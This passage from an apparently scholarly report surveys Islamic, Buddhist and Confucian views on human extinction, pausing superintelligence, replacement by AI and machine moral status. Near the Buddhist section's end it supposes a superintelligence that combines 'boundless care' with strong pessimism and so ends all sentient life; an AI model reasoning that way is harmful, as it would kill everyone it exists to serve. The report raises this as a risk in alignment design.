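| Definite harms first, counting the costs of the race | Present harms from building superintelligence | Future cures and wealth | Favourable |

The unfavourable reading looks weakest within this test, which assumes that the pause lowers extinction risk, even though the catastrophe itself remains uncertain. AbuTaleb and colleagues also favour caution about AI fatwas, which they reject partly because of harms that may only come later. They conclude that where harm is "credible and far-reaching, restraint is a necessity". Their case only partly supports a pause, because Muslims who go without AI fatwas can eventually ask a scholar, whereas some patients will die waiting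 for a cure that a pause delays.

A tester can use this application only to see where jurists might disagree. It is not a verdict derived from the method, because AbuTaleb and colleagues do not discuss extinction or a pause in building superintelligence, and they warn non-specialists against drawing conclusions from the method alone.

### Whether the Last Hour makes precaution pointless

Muslims believe that the world will end at an Hour whose time only God knows (Qur'an 7:187). This suggests an argument for doing nothing about extinction risk. If God has fixed the Hour, humanity cannot die out before it and nobody can postpone it. Hadiths seem to strengthen the argument because they list events that must happen before the Hour, including the return of Jesus, and people must still be alive to witness them.

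Umar's conduct during a plague is the best reply. Al-Bukhari records that the caliph was on his way to Syria when he heard that disease had broken out there. His advisers disagreed about whether to continue, and he decided to turn back. Abu Ubayda, one of his commanders, asked whether he was running from God's decree. Umar answered that he was running from God's decree to God's decree. He pointed out that a herdsman who comes to a valley with one green side and one barren side grazes his camels by God's decree whichever side he chooses.

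On this view, God's decree includes the precautions people take, so believers cannot use it as a reason to take none. Umar's decision to turn back resembles decisions about AI risk in some ways, because he was a ruler deciding for many people about a danger that might not have killed them. But he gave up little by turning back, so his decision doesn't show how much a society should give up for safety.

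A hadith that Ahmad ibn Hanbal records goes further. The Prophet says that if the Hour arrives while someone is holding a palm shoot, they should plant it if they can. Nobody will ever eat the dates, so a duty to do useful work can hold even when people know that its results will not last.

Abdelnour quotes a Quranic verse in which God does not change a people's condition until they change what is in themselves (13:11). He uses it to argue that Muslims should respond to AI by reforming themselves as well as by regulating it. The verse is also a reason not to wait passively for God to act, though neither the verse nor Abdelnour's argument is about extinction.

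The events that must precede the Hour raise the same difficulty as the Christian belief that people will be alive when Christ returns. As with that belief, these events require only some survivors, so they give no reason to let AI kill nearly everybody.

The belief that God has fixed the time of the Hour does not excuse developers from responsibility either. AbuTaleb and colleagues compare them with physicians, whom Islamic law holds liable for foreseeable harm. A careless physician has to pay compensation even though God has also decreed the time of the patient's death.

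### Keeping the option to refuse

AbuTaleb and colleagues assume that Muslims will use AI and ask on whose terms. Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thinks this concedes too much, because people who treat AI as inevitable can only negotiate the terms on which they accept it. Chaudhary (2024) argues in *The Future and the Artificial* that a good future must preserve "the option to say no" to AI, for individuals and whole communities, without disadvantaging those who refuse.

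The essay draws on the Qur'an's account of Moses. Pharaoh's sorcerers made staffs and ropes look like living snakes, which helped keep a tyrant in power. Chaudhary compares them to AI engineers, whose systems seem to have minds while the computing infrastructure and human labour behind them stay out of sight. Later, al-Samiri persuaded Moses's people to melt down their gold and worship a lowing calf made from it. Chaudhary likens this to companies melting humanity's writing and art into models that some people have begun to revere.

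The comparison with the sorcerers depends on the Islamic premise that life belongs to God. A secular liberal might defend the option to refuse without that premise, on grounds of autonomy. The Islamic tradition explains why Chaudhary cares about refusal, but it adds less to the argument for it.

Nobody can opt out of a superintelligence that might kill everyone the way they can refuse to use a chatbot, and a country that bans such a system remains exposed if another country builds it. Chaudhary does not call for an international pause, but the principle gives a reason for one. Because the principle concerns consent, that reason would hold at a much lower level of risk than the balancing method might require.

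Chaudhary also rejects "the total substitution of the artificial in the place of the natural" and criticises the ambition to fill the cosmos with computational "life", which supporters of the pro-successor view share. The essay therefore supports a derived verdict against replacing humanity, although it is the work of one scholar and has no official standing.

### Machines without souls in a world that praises God

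Most Muslim scholars who write about AI describe it as a tool. AbuTaleb and colleagues deny that AI systems have sentience, will or moral agency, and conclude that only the people who build, deploy or use a system can be liable for the harm it does. Abdelnour gives a theological reason. In the Qur'an, people understand with the heart, which is also the seat of moral judgement and openness to God, and a machine has no such heart. It cannot form the intention that makes prayer valid, so it cannot lead prayers however well it recites.

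The 33 papers behind Resolution 258 mostly agree. Ashaari and colleagues reviewed them all and found eight that dealt mainly with legal capacity. Islamic law divides this into the capacity to hold rights and duties, which even a newborn has, and the capacity to perform valid legal acts, which requires reason and will. All eight authors denied that AI is accountable before God's law in the way people are.

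One of them, Muhammad Akram Laldin of Malaysia, nevertheless set out three possibilities. AI might have no legal capacity, a limited capacity to hold rights and duties, or even a capacity to act in certain contexts. Ashaari and colleagues also criticise many of the papers for failing to distinguish today's narrow systems from a future AI with general, human-like intelligence, though they think even that AI would have no soul and no religious duties.

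A ruling on legal personality, which the Academy wants scholars to study, could leave open whether a machine has moral status. Companies can have legal personality although they feel nothing. Animals have no religious duties, yet al-Bukhari records a hadith about a woman whom God punished for locking up a cat until it starved. If a machine could suffer, its lack of accountability would likewise not make cruelty to it acceptable.

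One theme in the Qur'an also makes it harder to divide the world into conscious people and inert things. The Qur'an says that everything in the heavens and on earth glorifies God, "but you do not understand their glorification" (17:44). Islamonweb's *Tasbīḥ and Testimony*, an article by the graduate student Muhammed Shakir M, collects similar verses and the disputes about them. The fourteenth-century commentator Ibn Kathir took some of them literally and believed that mountains feel fear. Al-Zamakhshari, two centuries earlier, read the language as symbolic, meaning that things glorify God by being evidence of his power. The philosopher Mulla Sadra (d. 1640) held that everything that exists, even a mineral, has some degree of perception.

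Shakir M does not mention AI, and even on the literal reading, the theme would lend little support to moral claims about artificial minds. If everything praises God, then data centres, bricks and broken radios all do, so this praise doesn't show whether training a neural network gives it experiences of its own. People may also fell trees and quarry stone for good reasons, though Shakir M argues that they should treat nature as a community of fellow worshippers.

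If the verse about the Trust is read literally, the mountains understand the offer and fear it, yet they do not take on moral responsibility. This reading weakens the common inference that something not accountable to God cannot have feelings. A Muslim could then agree with AbuTaleb and colleagues about liability and still wonder whether a future machine might suffer.

Chaudhary's example leaves some room for this too. The sorcerers could not bring their staffs to life, but Moses's staff came alive because God commanded it. Even if engineers cannot create life, it does not follow that God would never give it to something they had made. No scholar cited here draws this conclusion, so it cannot count as a derived verdict.

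### Verdicts on the three questions

| Question | Islamic verdict | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Would it be wrong for people to wipe out humanity? | Yes | Stated for the killing, in Qur'an 5:32; the further loss is derived from al-Shatibi and al-Ghazali |
| Would it be wrong for humanity to die out because everyone freely stopped having children? | Yes, as a collective failure | Derived from al-Ghazali's account of marriage |
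| Would it be wrong for artificial minds to replace humanity? | Yes | Derived from Chaudhary's essay |
| What grounds human dignity? | God's honouring of the children of Adam, with stewardship as their task | Stated in Qur'an 17:70 and 2:30 |
| Do existing AI systems have moral status? | No; they are tools without sentience or will | Derived by AbuTaleb and colleagues; the Academy has not ruled |
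| Could a future artificial mind have moral status? | Unsettled | Neither stated nor derived; the Academy has only recommended a study of legal personality |

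## Buddhist ethics on extinction, dignity and artificial minds

Buddhists do not believe in a creator who made humanity for a purpose, so they cannot use the main Catholic and Islamic reasons for continuing the species. They start from the claim that life as ordinarily lived is unsatisfactory, and Buddhist practice aims to end that condition. This can sound like an argument that human extinction would be no loss.

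### Suffering, rebirth and release

Translators usually render the Sanskrit word *duḥkha* as suffering, but it also covers the unease of people whose lives are going well and who know it cannot last. In his essay *Buddhism and Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Calvin Baker attributes *duḥkha* to the illusion of a lasting self, which leads people to crave whatever seems good for that self and recoil from whatever seems bad. Buddhists hold that there is no such self, only a series of connected mental and physical events. On their analysis, pain becomes suffering only when a person recoils from it. A blood test hurts everyone, but a patient who finds it interesting instead of dreading it does not suffer in this sense.

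Traditional Buddhists believe that anyone who dies with their craving intact is born again, perhaps as an animal or a god, so death doesn't end suffering. Nirvana is the end of craving and therefore of rebirth. Theravada, the main form of Buddhism in Southeast Asia, follows the early discourses, which treat compassion as part of each practitioner's path to liberation. The ideal figure of Mahayana, the other major branch, is the bodhisattva, who vows to keep being reborn in order to free all other beings.

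### The argument that extinction is no loss

1. Unawakened existence is unsatisfactory.
2. The goal of Buddhist practice is to end it.
3. Human extinction would end it for everyone alive and prevent it for everyone who would have lived later.
4. Extinction would therefore do for humanity what practice does for one person.

An essay in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle notes that "nirvana" literally means extinction, and asks whether seeking it is a kind of death wish. What practitioners extinguish is greed, hatred and delusion, which they can do while alive. However, Contestabile's *Negative Utilitarianism and Buddhist Intuition* finds that some forms of Buddhism share with negative utilitarianism, a suffering-focused view, the intuition that non-existence is a perfect state. The reading of Buddhism as favoring extinction is therefore not just an outsider's misunderstanding.

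### If rebirth is true

If rebirth is true, the third premise fails, because people killed by an AI system would die with their craving intact and be reborn. Baker describes a similar obstacle to doing good, the "samsaric futility problem", named after samsara, the cycle of rebirth. Even if people turned Earth into a utopia, its inhabitants would eventually die and face duḥkha in another life, because the causes of duḥkha, including craving, would remain.

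Human extinction would also remove opportunities to escape the cycle of rebirth, since beings could no longer be born here as humans. Buddhists value human birth because animals cannot follow the teaching and gods are too comfortable to feel the need for it. In the early discourses, the Buddha illustrates its rarity with a blind turtle that surfaces once a century in an ocean where a yoke with a single hole drifts. The turtle is more likely to put its neck through the hole than a being in the lower realms is to regain a human birth. Śāntideva, an eighth-century Mahayana monk and philosopher, repeats the comparison.

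The loss might not be permanent, however. On some traditional accounts, samsara contains infinitely many worlds, so human births could continue elsewhere. *Ancient precedents of longtermist thinking*, a post on an effective altruism forum, notes that Buddhists measure time in vast ages called kalpas and expect a future Buddha, Maitreya, but have no concept of existential risk. Yet the post also describes how Buddhists carved their scriptures in stone for people in the far future. They evidently thought the teaching was worth preserving even though they expected another Buddha.

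None of the scholars cited here applies the turtle comparison to extinction by AI. A tester can record the lost human births as a reason found in the texts, but not as a verdict derived from them.

### If rebirth is dropped

Many Buddhists today doubt or reject rebirth. On their view, death ends a person's suffering, so the third premise is true and the argument depends on how bad unawakened life is. Baker distinguishes strong pessimists, who think there are no goods at all, only duḥkha and its absence, from weak pessimists, who think life contains real goods but that the bad outweighs them, at least for now.

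| Belief | What human extinction does | The empty world afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rebirth | Sends people to other births and removes human ones | A setback, perhaps temporary |
| No rebirth, strong pessimism | Ends suffering at no cost | An improvement |
| No rebirth, weak pessimism | Ends suffering but also the chance of awakening | Neither good nor bad, but worse than a world of awakened people |

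Without rebirth, strong pessimism implies that the best possible act would be to destroy all sentient life, which philosophers call the null-bomb implication. Baker considers this a decisive reason to reject strong pessimism and also argues that the view is a misreading of the tradition. In the early discourses, the Buddha denies that awakened people cease to exist when they die, and nirvana is "the greatest bliss". Śāntideva wishes all beings immeasurable life. Baker also finds it hard to believe that the best experience of someone's life was bad for them.

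Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Someone who rejects rebirth can hardly rely on the Buddha's remarks about what happens to awakened people after death. The appeal to our best experiences also depends on what seems plausible to Baker, and a tester should be wary of a reading that matches the interpreter's existing views. The descriptions of bliss are better evidence because they also apply to people who are still alive. On balance, they make weak pessimism the more faithful reading.

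Rebirth probably can't be removed so neatly, either. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Buddhist philosophy, Indian* (1998), the strongest motive for accepting the doctrine was to make people accountable for their actions to the very end of their lives. The tester should therefore score the traditional version with rebirth and record the modern version in a note.

### What the ban on killing rules out

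Even a Buddhist who accepted strong pessimism would not be permitted to detonate the null-bomb. The first precept, which applies to laypeople as well as monks, is to abstain from taking life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics in Indian Buddhism* describes the ideal as renouncing all violence, though it acknowledges cases where killing seems almost unavoidable.

A story in the early monastic code comes very close to the argument for extinction. The Buddha taught some monks to meditate on the foulness of the body and then went into retreat. Disgusted with their bodies, many of them killed themselves or asked a man named Migalaṇḍika to kill them. He felt remorse until a demon congratulated him for bringing across those who had not yet crossed over, and he went on to kill many more. When the Buddha returned, he ruled that a monk would be expelled for killing a human being or for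 encouraging anyone to die, even as an escape from suffering.

Theravada commentators count an act as killing only if the person knows that the victim is alive and intends the death. A developer who gambles with humanity's survival does not intend anyone to die, so the precept against killing may not, by itself, forbid the gamble. Compassion for everyone at risk is a better basis for condemning it. The precept also doesn't forbid an extinction in which nobody kills anyone, or oblige people to prevent one. Knutsson (2022), a secular paper, argues that people who think extinction would be less bad than continued existence may permissibly make many choices about risks and priorities that affect extinction. A strongly pessimistic Buddhist could likewise keep the precept and still score an intervention zero if its only benefit was human survival.

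Mahayana writers allow exceptions that Theravada does not. Śāntideva permits a compassionate person to do what is normally forbidden if it will do good. In a well-known Mahayana scripture, a ship's captain kills a robber who is about to murder 500 passengers, partly to spare the robber the consequences of the crime in later lives. This reasoning would not justify killing all of humanity, because that would save nobody and, if rebirth is true, would not even free the victims from suffering. Both branches therefore reject it, though they disagree about some other killings.

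### Whether Buddhists add up suffering

The null-bomb implication also depends on the assumption that Buddhists should bring about whichever outcome contains the least suffering. That would make Buddhism a kind of utilitarianism, and most scholars deny that early Buddhism is utilitarian. The case for reading Śāntideva as a utilitarian is stronger, because he wrote that a compassionate person must cause one being's suffering if doing so ends the suffering of many.

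Baker doubts even this case because of a vow common in Zen, a Mahayana tradition: "Beings are numberless; I vow to save them." If there are infinitely many beings, total suffering may be infinite, and freeing any finite number of them would leave it infinite. Someone who cared only about the total would then have no reason to help anyone, yet bodhisattvas help anyway. This suggests that they are not trying to improve a total. The evidence is weak, though, because Buddhists may not have noticed the problem.

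*The Cultivation of Virtue in Buddhist Ethics* (Fink, 2013) defends a different reading, that Buddhist ethics is about character. This fits the Buddha's first sermon, in which he names craving for non-existence as a cause of suffering, along with craving for pleasure and for existence. Wanting humanity to disappear because life is painful would therefore be an instance of the craving that causes suffering, rather than a way to end it.

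Buddhists can reject the null-bomb without being obliged to fill the universe with people. Baker thinks they would find it alien to create new beings just so those beings could also overcome suffering, and would rather help those who already exist. If so, it would not be wrong for everyone to freely stop having children. Baker warns that scholars have done very little work on the question. A believer in rebirth could reply that parents give an existing being a human birth rather than create a new one, but no scholar cited here makes that argument.

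Concern for the distant future also competes with concern for the present. According to another essay in Tricycle, the bodhisattva vow is about as long-term a commitment as there is, but it is hard to imagine a Buddhist disregarding present suffering for the sake of future beings, however numerous. This might affect how much a Buddhist would spend on reducing extinction risk, but it doesn't make reducing the risk bad.

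### Dignity without a permanent self

If people have no permanent self, human dignity cannot rest on one. Baker concludes that Buddhism recognises no sacred human essence to preserve, so Buddhists could accept radical changes to human biology if those changes relieved suffering without harmful side effects. For instance, Buddhists should welcome brain stimulation during meditation if it helped people see through the illusion of self. Pope Leo's argument that limits are part of being a person has little force on this view.

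Buddhist ethics bases much of its moral concern on shared sentience, where other traditions appeal to dignity. Śāntideva argues that we should relieve the suffering of others, including animals, because it is suffering just as ours is, and nothing about ourselves entitles us to special treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry reports that human life is even more precious than animal life, which fits the belief that humans have a better chance of awakening. Many Mahayana Buddhists also hold that every sentient being has Buddha-nature, the capacity to become a Buddha. Theravada has no such doctrine, but it too treats human birth as a rare opportunity.

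This may protect individuals less firmly than human dignity does in the Catholic sense. Śāntideva's line about one being suffering for many praises self-sacrifice, though on its own it sounds like permission to sacrifice other people. The next verse gives the example of a bodhisattva who accepts his own death to help others. The broader permission to break rules out of compassion is more worrying, since a government could invoke it to justify harsh enforcement of a pause in AI development. For Buddhists, the precepts are the strongest protection against such abuses, and Theravada leaves less room to set them aside than Mahayana does.

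### Whether a machine could suffer

Buddhist concern extends to any being that can suffer, whatever its origin or materials, so it could include a machine. But on Baker's account, a creature suffers only if it has at least a minimal sense of being someone for whom things can go well or badly. Baker thinks dogs very probably have this sense and is unsure about worms and insects. By the same standard, a robot with damage sensors might not suffer, and a chatbot's calling itself "I" does not show that it can suffer.

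In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) propose care as another criterion. They define stress as the gap between a system's current state and its best state, and suggest this is a good translation of *duḥkha*. Care is concern for relieving stress, and intelligence is the capacity to identify stress and seek relief from it. The range of things a being can care about can grow, from a bacterium's local sugar supply to a human's plans for the next century. A bodhisattva's vow extends care to all beings at all times, so Doctor and colleagues recommend the vow as a design principle for AI.

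Doctor and colleagues argue that what a being is made of should not determine whether it matters morally. They imagine that a person's spouse receives an engineered kidney, then more artificial organs, and finally an entirely artificial brain that works as the old one did. It is hard to say at which replacement the spouse would stop mattering morally. They propose that our duties to any being should depend on how much care it can show for others, now or potentially.

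The thought experiment is a good argument against ruling out machines because of what they are made of, but the criterion has two problems. First, Doctor and colleagues do not require a system to be self-aware to have goals, and they compare stress to the error score that developers use to train AI. A thermostat in a cold room would then have a little stress, which few Buddhists would call suffering. Second, the criterion makes our duties to a being depend on its concern for others, whereas Buddhist compassion extends to beings that suffer even if they care about nobody else.

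### The Dalai Lama on computers

The main Buddhist obstacle to artificial minds is the doctrine that consciousness does not come from matter. According to Tricycle, the Dalai Lama explained it to Western scientists in Dharamsala, India, in 1987. The conversations appear in Hayward and Varela's *Gentle Bridges*. In an excerpt reprinted as Phayul's *Computers and The Buddha Nature*, he discusses a mediocre chess player who writes a program and then loses to it. He says the program's win doesn't show that the computer has cognition, because each moment of cognition has to continue from an earlier one. In his view, matter can contribute to consciousness but can never be its main cause.

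Under the same doctrine, a machine could become conscious in another way. The Dalai Lama said that an existing stream of consciousness might conceivably enter a computer if the machine became a suitable basis for it, and that we would have to wait to find out. He even found it hard to say that a computer was not a living being. On this view, engineers could never manufacture a mind but might build something that a mind could enter. Inspecting the code might not show whether a mind had entered, since two identical machines could differ in whether they were conscious.

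The Dalai Lama is the most prominent teacher of Tibetan Buddhism, but he doesn't speak for Theravada or Zen, and his 1987 comments were him thinking aloud, decades before modern AI. *Mind & Life Dialogue XXXIX* (2025), published by his office, reports on a meeting about AI in Dharamsala, attended by more than 120 scientists, monastics and others. One monk, Geshé Lodoe Sangpo, said that AI cannot love but can help people love better. When the Dalai Lama received the participants, the remarks his office quotes did not mention machine minds, so his 1987 comments are still the more useful evidence of his view.

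Buddhists who give up rebirth can more easily accept artificial minds. If consciousness does not pass from life to life, it presumably depends on physical processes, and silicon might support it as well as brain tissue does. But giving up rebirth also strengthens the argument that extinction would be no loss.

### Freedom of attention

In *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, Hershock (2025) is more concerned about what AI does to human minds. Hershock, a Buddhist philosopher at the East-West Center in Honolulu, starts from the doctrine of karma, which holds that people's values, intentions and actions shape what they experience. People can change their values and intentions, but only if they can direct their own attention. Companies whose AI systems capture attention and reinforce craving weaken this ability. "Without freedom-of-attention," Hershock writes, "there can be no true freedom-of-intention",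 and choice then becomes impossible to distinguish from compulsion.

Hershock therefore distinguishes the technical alignment problem from an "alignment predicament". A system could do exactly what its users want and still amplify their conflicting values and worst habits. Hershock does not reject alignment research but considers it insufficient. Hershock's *Intimacy as a Quality of Attending* (2026) extends the argument to relationships, whose quality depends on how people attend to each other.

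In the 2025 essay, Hershock calls the attention economy an existential risk, meaning a threat to people's capacity to lead free lives, not extinction. Permanent and universal compulsion could count as an existential risk as this report uses the term, but Hershock does not predict that it would be permanent. A tester who assumed Hershock meant extinction could wrongly record Buddhist support for every measure that reduces extinction risk.

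The Immanent Frame's *For all intents and purposes (the ecology)* (2025) also directs attention away from the machine's own mind. It uses Yogācāra, a Mahayana school that analyses how inner and outer worlds shape each other, to examine the material and cultural conditions behind language models. It warns that ignoring those conditions can cause suffering.

### Testing Buddhist principles on a language model

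*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats Buddhism as a source of alignment methods and proposes building four principles into AI systems: mindfulness (monitoring one's own thinking), emptiness (holding beliefs and goals lightly), non-duality (not separating self from others) and boundless care for all beings. Developers could build these into a system's design, its written principles or the rewards used in training. The experiments tested the simpler method of adding instructions to prompts.

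In the main experiment, the researchers gave 100 potentially harmful requests from the AILuminate safety benchmark to GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. They gave it each request once without extra instructions and once with each of six contemplative instructions. GPT-4o also rated the answers.

| Instruction | Average safety score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.4 |
| Emptiness | 64.7 |
| Relaxing prior assumptions | 68.9 |
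| Mindfulness | 69.4 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 |
| All four principles combined | 74.7 |

Every gain was statistically significant except the one from emptiness. The combined instruction raised the average by 15.3 points, a large effect of about 0.96 standard deviations. The abstract reports a larger increase in cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate.

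The "safety" score partly measures style. Wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance made up 40% of it, so an instruction to be compassionate could raise the score without making the answer safer. When a student asked for help cheating on a test, GPT-4o without extra instructions refused. The paper faults this answer for not addressing the underlying problem, although the answer is safe. The paper also lacks a comparison with a secular instruction of similar length to reflect on ethics. The instruction to relax prior assumptions, which puts emptiness in more technical terms, did better than the one on emptiness. The gains may therefore come simply from asking the model to reflect.

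The instruction on boundless care directs the model to put relieving suffering first and to apply rules flexibly. That may be harmless in a chatbot, but a superintelligence that combined it with strong pessimism would have a reason to end all sentient life. The combined instruction warns against harming others but contains no fixed rule against killing. Anyone who builds Buddhist compassion into a powerful system would have good reason to include the first precept as well.

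The paper leaves open whether a system must be conscious to fully understand these principles, but argues that imitating them could still make it safer. Its results therefore don't show whether such a system would have moral status.

### Verdicts on the three questions

| Question | Buddhist verdict | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Would it be wrong for people to wipe out humanity? | Yes | Stated for the killing, in the first precept; the loss of human births is a further reason in the texts |
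| Would it be wrong for humanity to die out because everyone freely stopped having children? | Probably not | Derived from Baker's doubts about creating new beings |
| Would it be wrong for artificial minds to replace humanity? | Yes, if they did so by killing; otherwise silence | Stated for the killing, in the first precept |
| What grounds human dignity? | No fixed essence; sentience and the capacity for awakening take its place | Sentience stated by Śāntideva; the absence of an essence derived by Baker; Buddha-nature stated in Mahayana texts only |
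| Do existing AI systems have moral status? | Unsettled | The Dalai Lama's 1987 remarks are tentative and predate these systems |
| Could a future artificial mind have moral status? | Yes, though Buddhists disagree about what it would take | Derived by Doctor and colleagues; the Dalai Lama allows that a computer could become conscious |

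## Confucian ethics on extinction, dignity and artificial minds

A Buddhist can probably accept a world in which everyone freely stops having children. A Confucian would find this much harder, because in Confucian ethics people owe it to their parents and ancestors to leave descendants. The Confucian case against extinction therefore starts from the family and is hard to extend to strangers and the distant future.

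### Humaneness, ritual and filial duty

The highest Confucian virtue is *ren*, or humaneness. People learn and express it through *li*, or ritual propriety, which covers funerals, ancestral offerings and everyday courtesies such as shaking hands. The conduct *li* requires depends on a person's roles as a parent, child, spouse, friend, ruler or minister. Confucians think these relationships make people who they are, an idea many African philosophers share.

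Filial duty (*xiao*) is care and reverence for parents and ancestors. Mencius, the fourth-century BCE thinker whom the tradition ranks second only to Confucius, put it first among duties. In *Li Lou I*, a chapter of the *Mencius*, he calls serving one's parents the root of all other service (Chinese Text Project).

### Why ending a family line is wrong

In the same chapter, Mencius says there are three ways to be unfilial and that the worst is having no heir. His example is the legendary sage-king Shun, who married without telling his parents because he feared he would otherwise have no heir. Mencius reports that good judges thought this was as acceptable as telling them, so the duty to have heirs can override an ordinary rule of filial respect.

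A passage in the Book of Rites helps to explain why heirs matter so much. Qiu and Cheng (2025), in *Would Confucianism Support Companion Robots?*, quote its statement that marriage secures both the services in the ancestral temple and the continuation of the family line. From these texts one can build an argument against extinction:

1. People owe their parents and ancestors service, even after the ancestors have died.
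2. Only descendants can carry on that service.
3. People who choose to leave no descendants therefore fail all their ancestors.
4. Human extinction would leave every family without descendants.
5. Anyone who caused it would bring this failure on every family at once.

The last step goes beyond Mencius, who blamed people for neglecting to have heirs, not for depriving others of them. Confucius's rule "Do not impose on others what you yourself do not desire" supplies the missing premise. Confucius also regarded childlessness as a terrible fate. According to Mencius, he said that whoever first made wooden figures to bury with the dead must have had no descendants.

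Mencius places the duty to have children on each individual, whereas Aquinas places it on the multitude. So if everyone freely stopped having children, many people would each be doing wrong. This has some practical relevance, since Qiu and Cheng report that marriage registrations in China fell by 20.5% in 2024, to 6.106 million. *Confucian filiality revisited* (2024) points out that people have often misused the ideal of filiality. A government that wanted more births could use it to press women into having children.

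Other Confucian arguments concern humanity's place in the universe. In the Doctrine of the Mean, one of the Confucian classics, a completely sincere person can develop their own nature, then other people's, then that of animals and things, and so assist the nourishing powers of Heaven and Earth and form a triad with them. The Book of Rites calls human beings the "heart-mind" of Heaven and Earth, which Ni (2014), in *Seek and You Will Find It; Let Go and You Will Lose It*, interprets as the conscience of the universe. Human extinction would leave the triad without its human member. But the Doctrine of the Mean describes only what a sincere person can achieve, so an argument against extinction needs the added premise that there must always be someone to achieve it.

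*Moral Responsibilities to Future Generations*, a 2018 Utrecht University dissertation, comes closer to supplying this premise. It starts from *shengsheng*, the ceaseless generation of life, and concludes that people must protect the vitality of the world and enable future generations to realise their nature. The dissertation is about climate change, but its reasoning applies equally to a technology that could end human life.

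### Graded care and the distant future

Confucians think people should care more about those close to them than about strangers. Mencius complains that people look far away for the path of duty when it lies near at hand, and says the whole land would be at peace if everyone loved their parents and respected their elders. People born a thousand years from now are about as distant from us as anyone can be.

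Suppose that someone cares half as much about each generation as about the one before it. Confucians don't assign such numbers, but the example shows what is at stake. The tenth generation from now would count 1/1,024 as much as the present one. Since

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1,

all later generations together, if each were as large as ours, would count only as much as the people alive today. The total utilitarian's case for reducing extinction risk would lose nearly all its force.

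Graded care could even favour taking the risk. If superintelligence might cure a dying father, his daughter has a filial reason to want it soon, much as people now alive have a selfish reason on Bostrom's calculation. But Mencius ranks having no posterity as worse than other filial failures, so she could not ignore a serious chance that the family would die out.

The duty to continue a lineage doesn't weaken as descendants become more distant, because people owe it to their parents and ancestors. Someone who builds a system that will kill everyone in 300 years is failing their own parents today. However, one surviving branch is enough to continue a family, so the duty gives no reason to prefer ten billion descendants to ten thousand. It also gives a person little reason to care whether other people's descendants live well.

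Hourdequin and Wong (2021), in *Confucianism and Intergenerational Ethics*, argue that gratitude widens the duty. People cannot repay dead ancestors, but they can honour what they received by ensuring that later generations flourish. The relevant community can then include students and fellow citizens as well as children.

Hu, in *Moral Motivation for Future Generations, Naturally*, doubts that this extends far enough into the future, because later people may share neither our blood nor our culture and may reject what we hand down. Han Feizi, a philosopher of the third century BCE and a critic of the Confucians, mocked the idea of owing loyalty to the past. He wrote that a sage once taught people to live in nests, but that anyone who built one in his own time would be a laughing stock. Hu also points out that every community eventually ends, and asks why its members should care about anyone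 who lives afterwards.

Hu's answer draws on Mencius's claim that anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion. People in the future will presumably have the same basic emotions, so we can share their fears and joys without knowing who they are. Mencius reasoned similarly with King Xuan of Qi, who had pitied an ox but not his own distant subjects.

Compassion is a good reason to avoid leaving future people a ruined world. It is a weaker reason to ensure that they exist, because compassion for the child at the well depends on there being a child. The duty to continue the family line does require descendants, but it has little bearing on strangers. A Confucian who opposes extinction and also cares about humanity's distant future therefore needs both arguments.

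### Whether people can lose their dignity

Mencius thought that everyone has four "sprouts" of virtue: compassion, shame, deference and a sense of right and wrong. Xunzi, another early Confucian, thought human nature was bad but believed people could learn to be good. He also ranked beings by what they possess. Fire and water have vital energy, plants also have life, animals also have consciousness, and humans also have a sense of what is right, which makes them the most valuable.

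Both thinkers base human worth on the capacity for virtue, but readers disagree about whether a person can lose it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mencius (c. 372–289 B.C.E.)*, Mencius believed that people can squander their innate goodness but never lose it altogether. On that reading, dignity could be inborn and permanent. Ni emphasises a passage in which Mencius compares a corrupted person to a mountain stripped bare by axes and grazing animals, and describes such a person as "not far removed from an animal". Ni concludes that dignity is an achievement that grows as people develop their moral potential.

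Mencius's account of dignity could leave people who behave badly or lack empathy unprotected. Ni cites an estimate that up to 4% of people are sociopaths and admits that, if Mencius were only describing human beings, his theory might exclude more people than Kant's, which bases dignity on reason. But Ni thinks Mencius was mainly telling people how to live. A humane person who meets cruelty first asks whether they are at fault. Even after giving up on the other person, they still refuse to treat that person inhumanely, because they respect others out of a desire to be fully human themselves.

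Ni's view protects victims in one important way, since nobody can take away another person's dignity by humiliating them. It is less reassuring when officials are inhumane, because appealing to their humanity may not move them, whereas a right gives victims a claim against an abusive government whatever its officials are like. Ni adds, however, that society must protect the conditions people need for a dignified life.

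Mencius also gives guidance on emergencies. The rites forbade a man to touch his sister-in-law's hand, but Mencius said that only a wolf would let her drown for that reason. When his questioner asked why he didn't rescue the drowning kingdom too, he replied that a kingdom has to be rescued with right principles. A Confucian could therefore relax ordinary rules to prevent a catastrophe, but could not accept tyranny as a way to prevent it.

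### Rites instead of rights for robots

If worth depends on the capacity for virtue, a machine might one day have worth. Xunzi's ranking of beings doesn't settle whether it would, because the ranking places moral reasoning above life and consciousness, and an AI system might reason about right and wrong without being alive or conscious.

The business ethicists Kim and Strudler propose treating robots as bearers of rites rather than rights, which they argue set individuals against each other. In a rite, each participant has a role, and the value comes from performing it well together. Their model is a basketball team. If the point guard fails to pass to a teammate standing free under the basket, the whole team can complain that she played her role badly, without having to say that she violated the teammate's right to the ball.

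Kim and Strudler apply this to Atlas, a humanoid robot that Boston Dynamics employees kicked and pushed in a video. They argue that an engineer who recklessly endangers the robot fails in a role but does not violate any right. Kicking it to test its balance may be acceptable, but kicking it for fun would corrupt the engineer's character. They conclude that people should assign obligations to robots but not grant them rights.

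Kim and Strudler concede that present robots lack the mental and emotional capacities to take part in rites. If minds are defined by what they do, future robots could acquire these capacities. If minds also require conscious experience, Kim and Strudler still think robots could have an elevated status, as mountains do in Japanese culture. They argue that people who make machines in their own image and then treat them with contempt degrade themselves. This recalls Confucius's angry remark about burial figures, though Mencius repeated it to shame a ruler who let living people starve.

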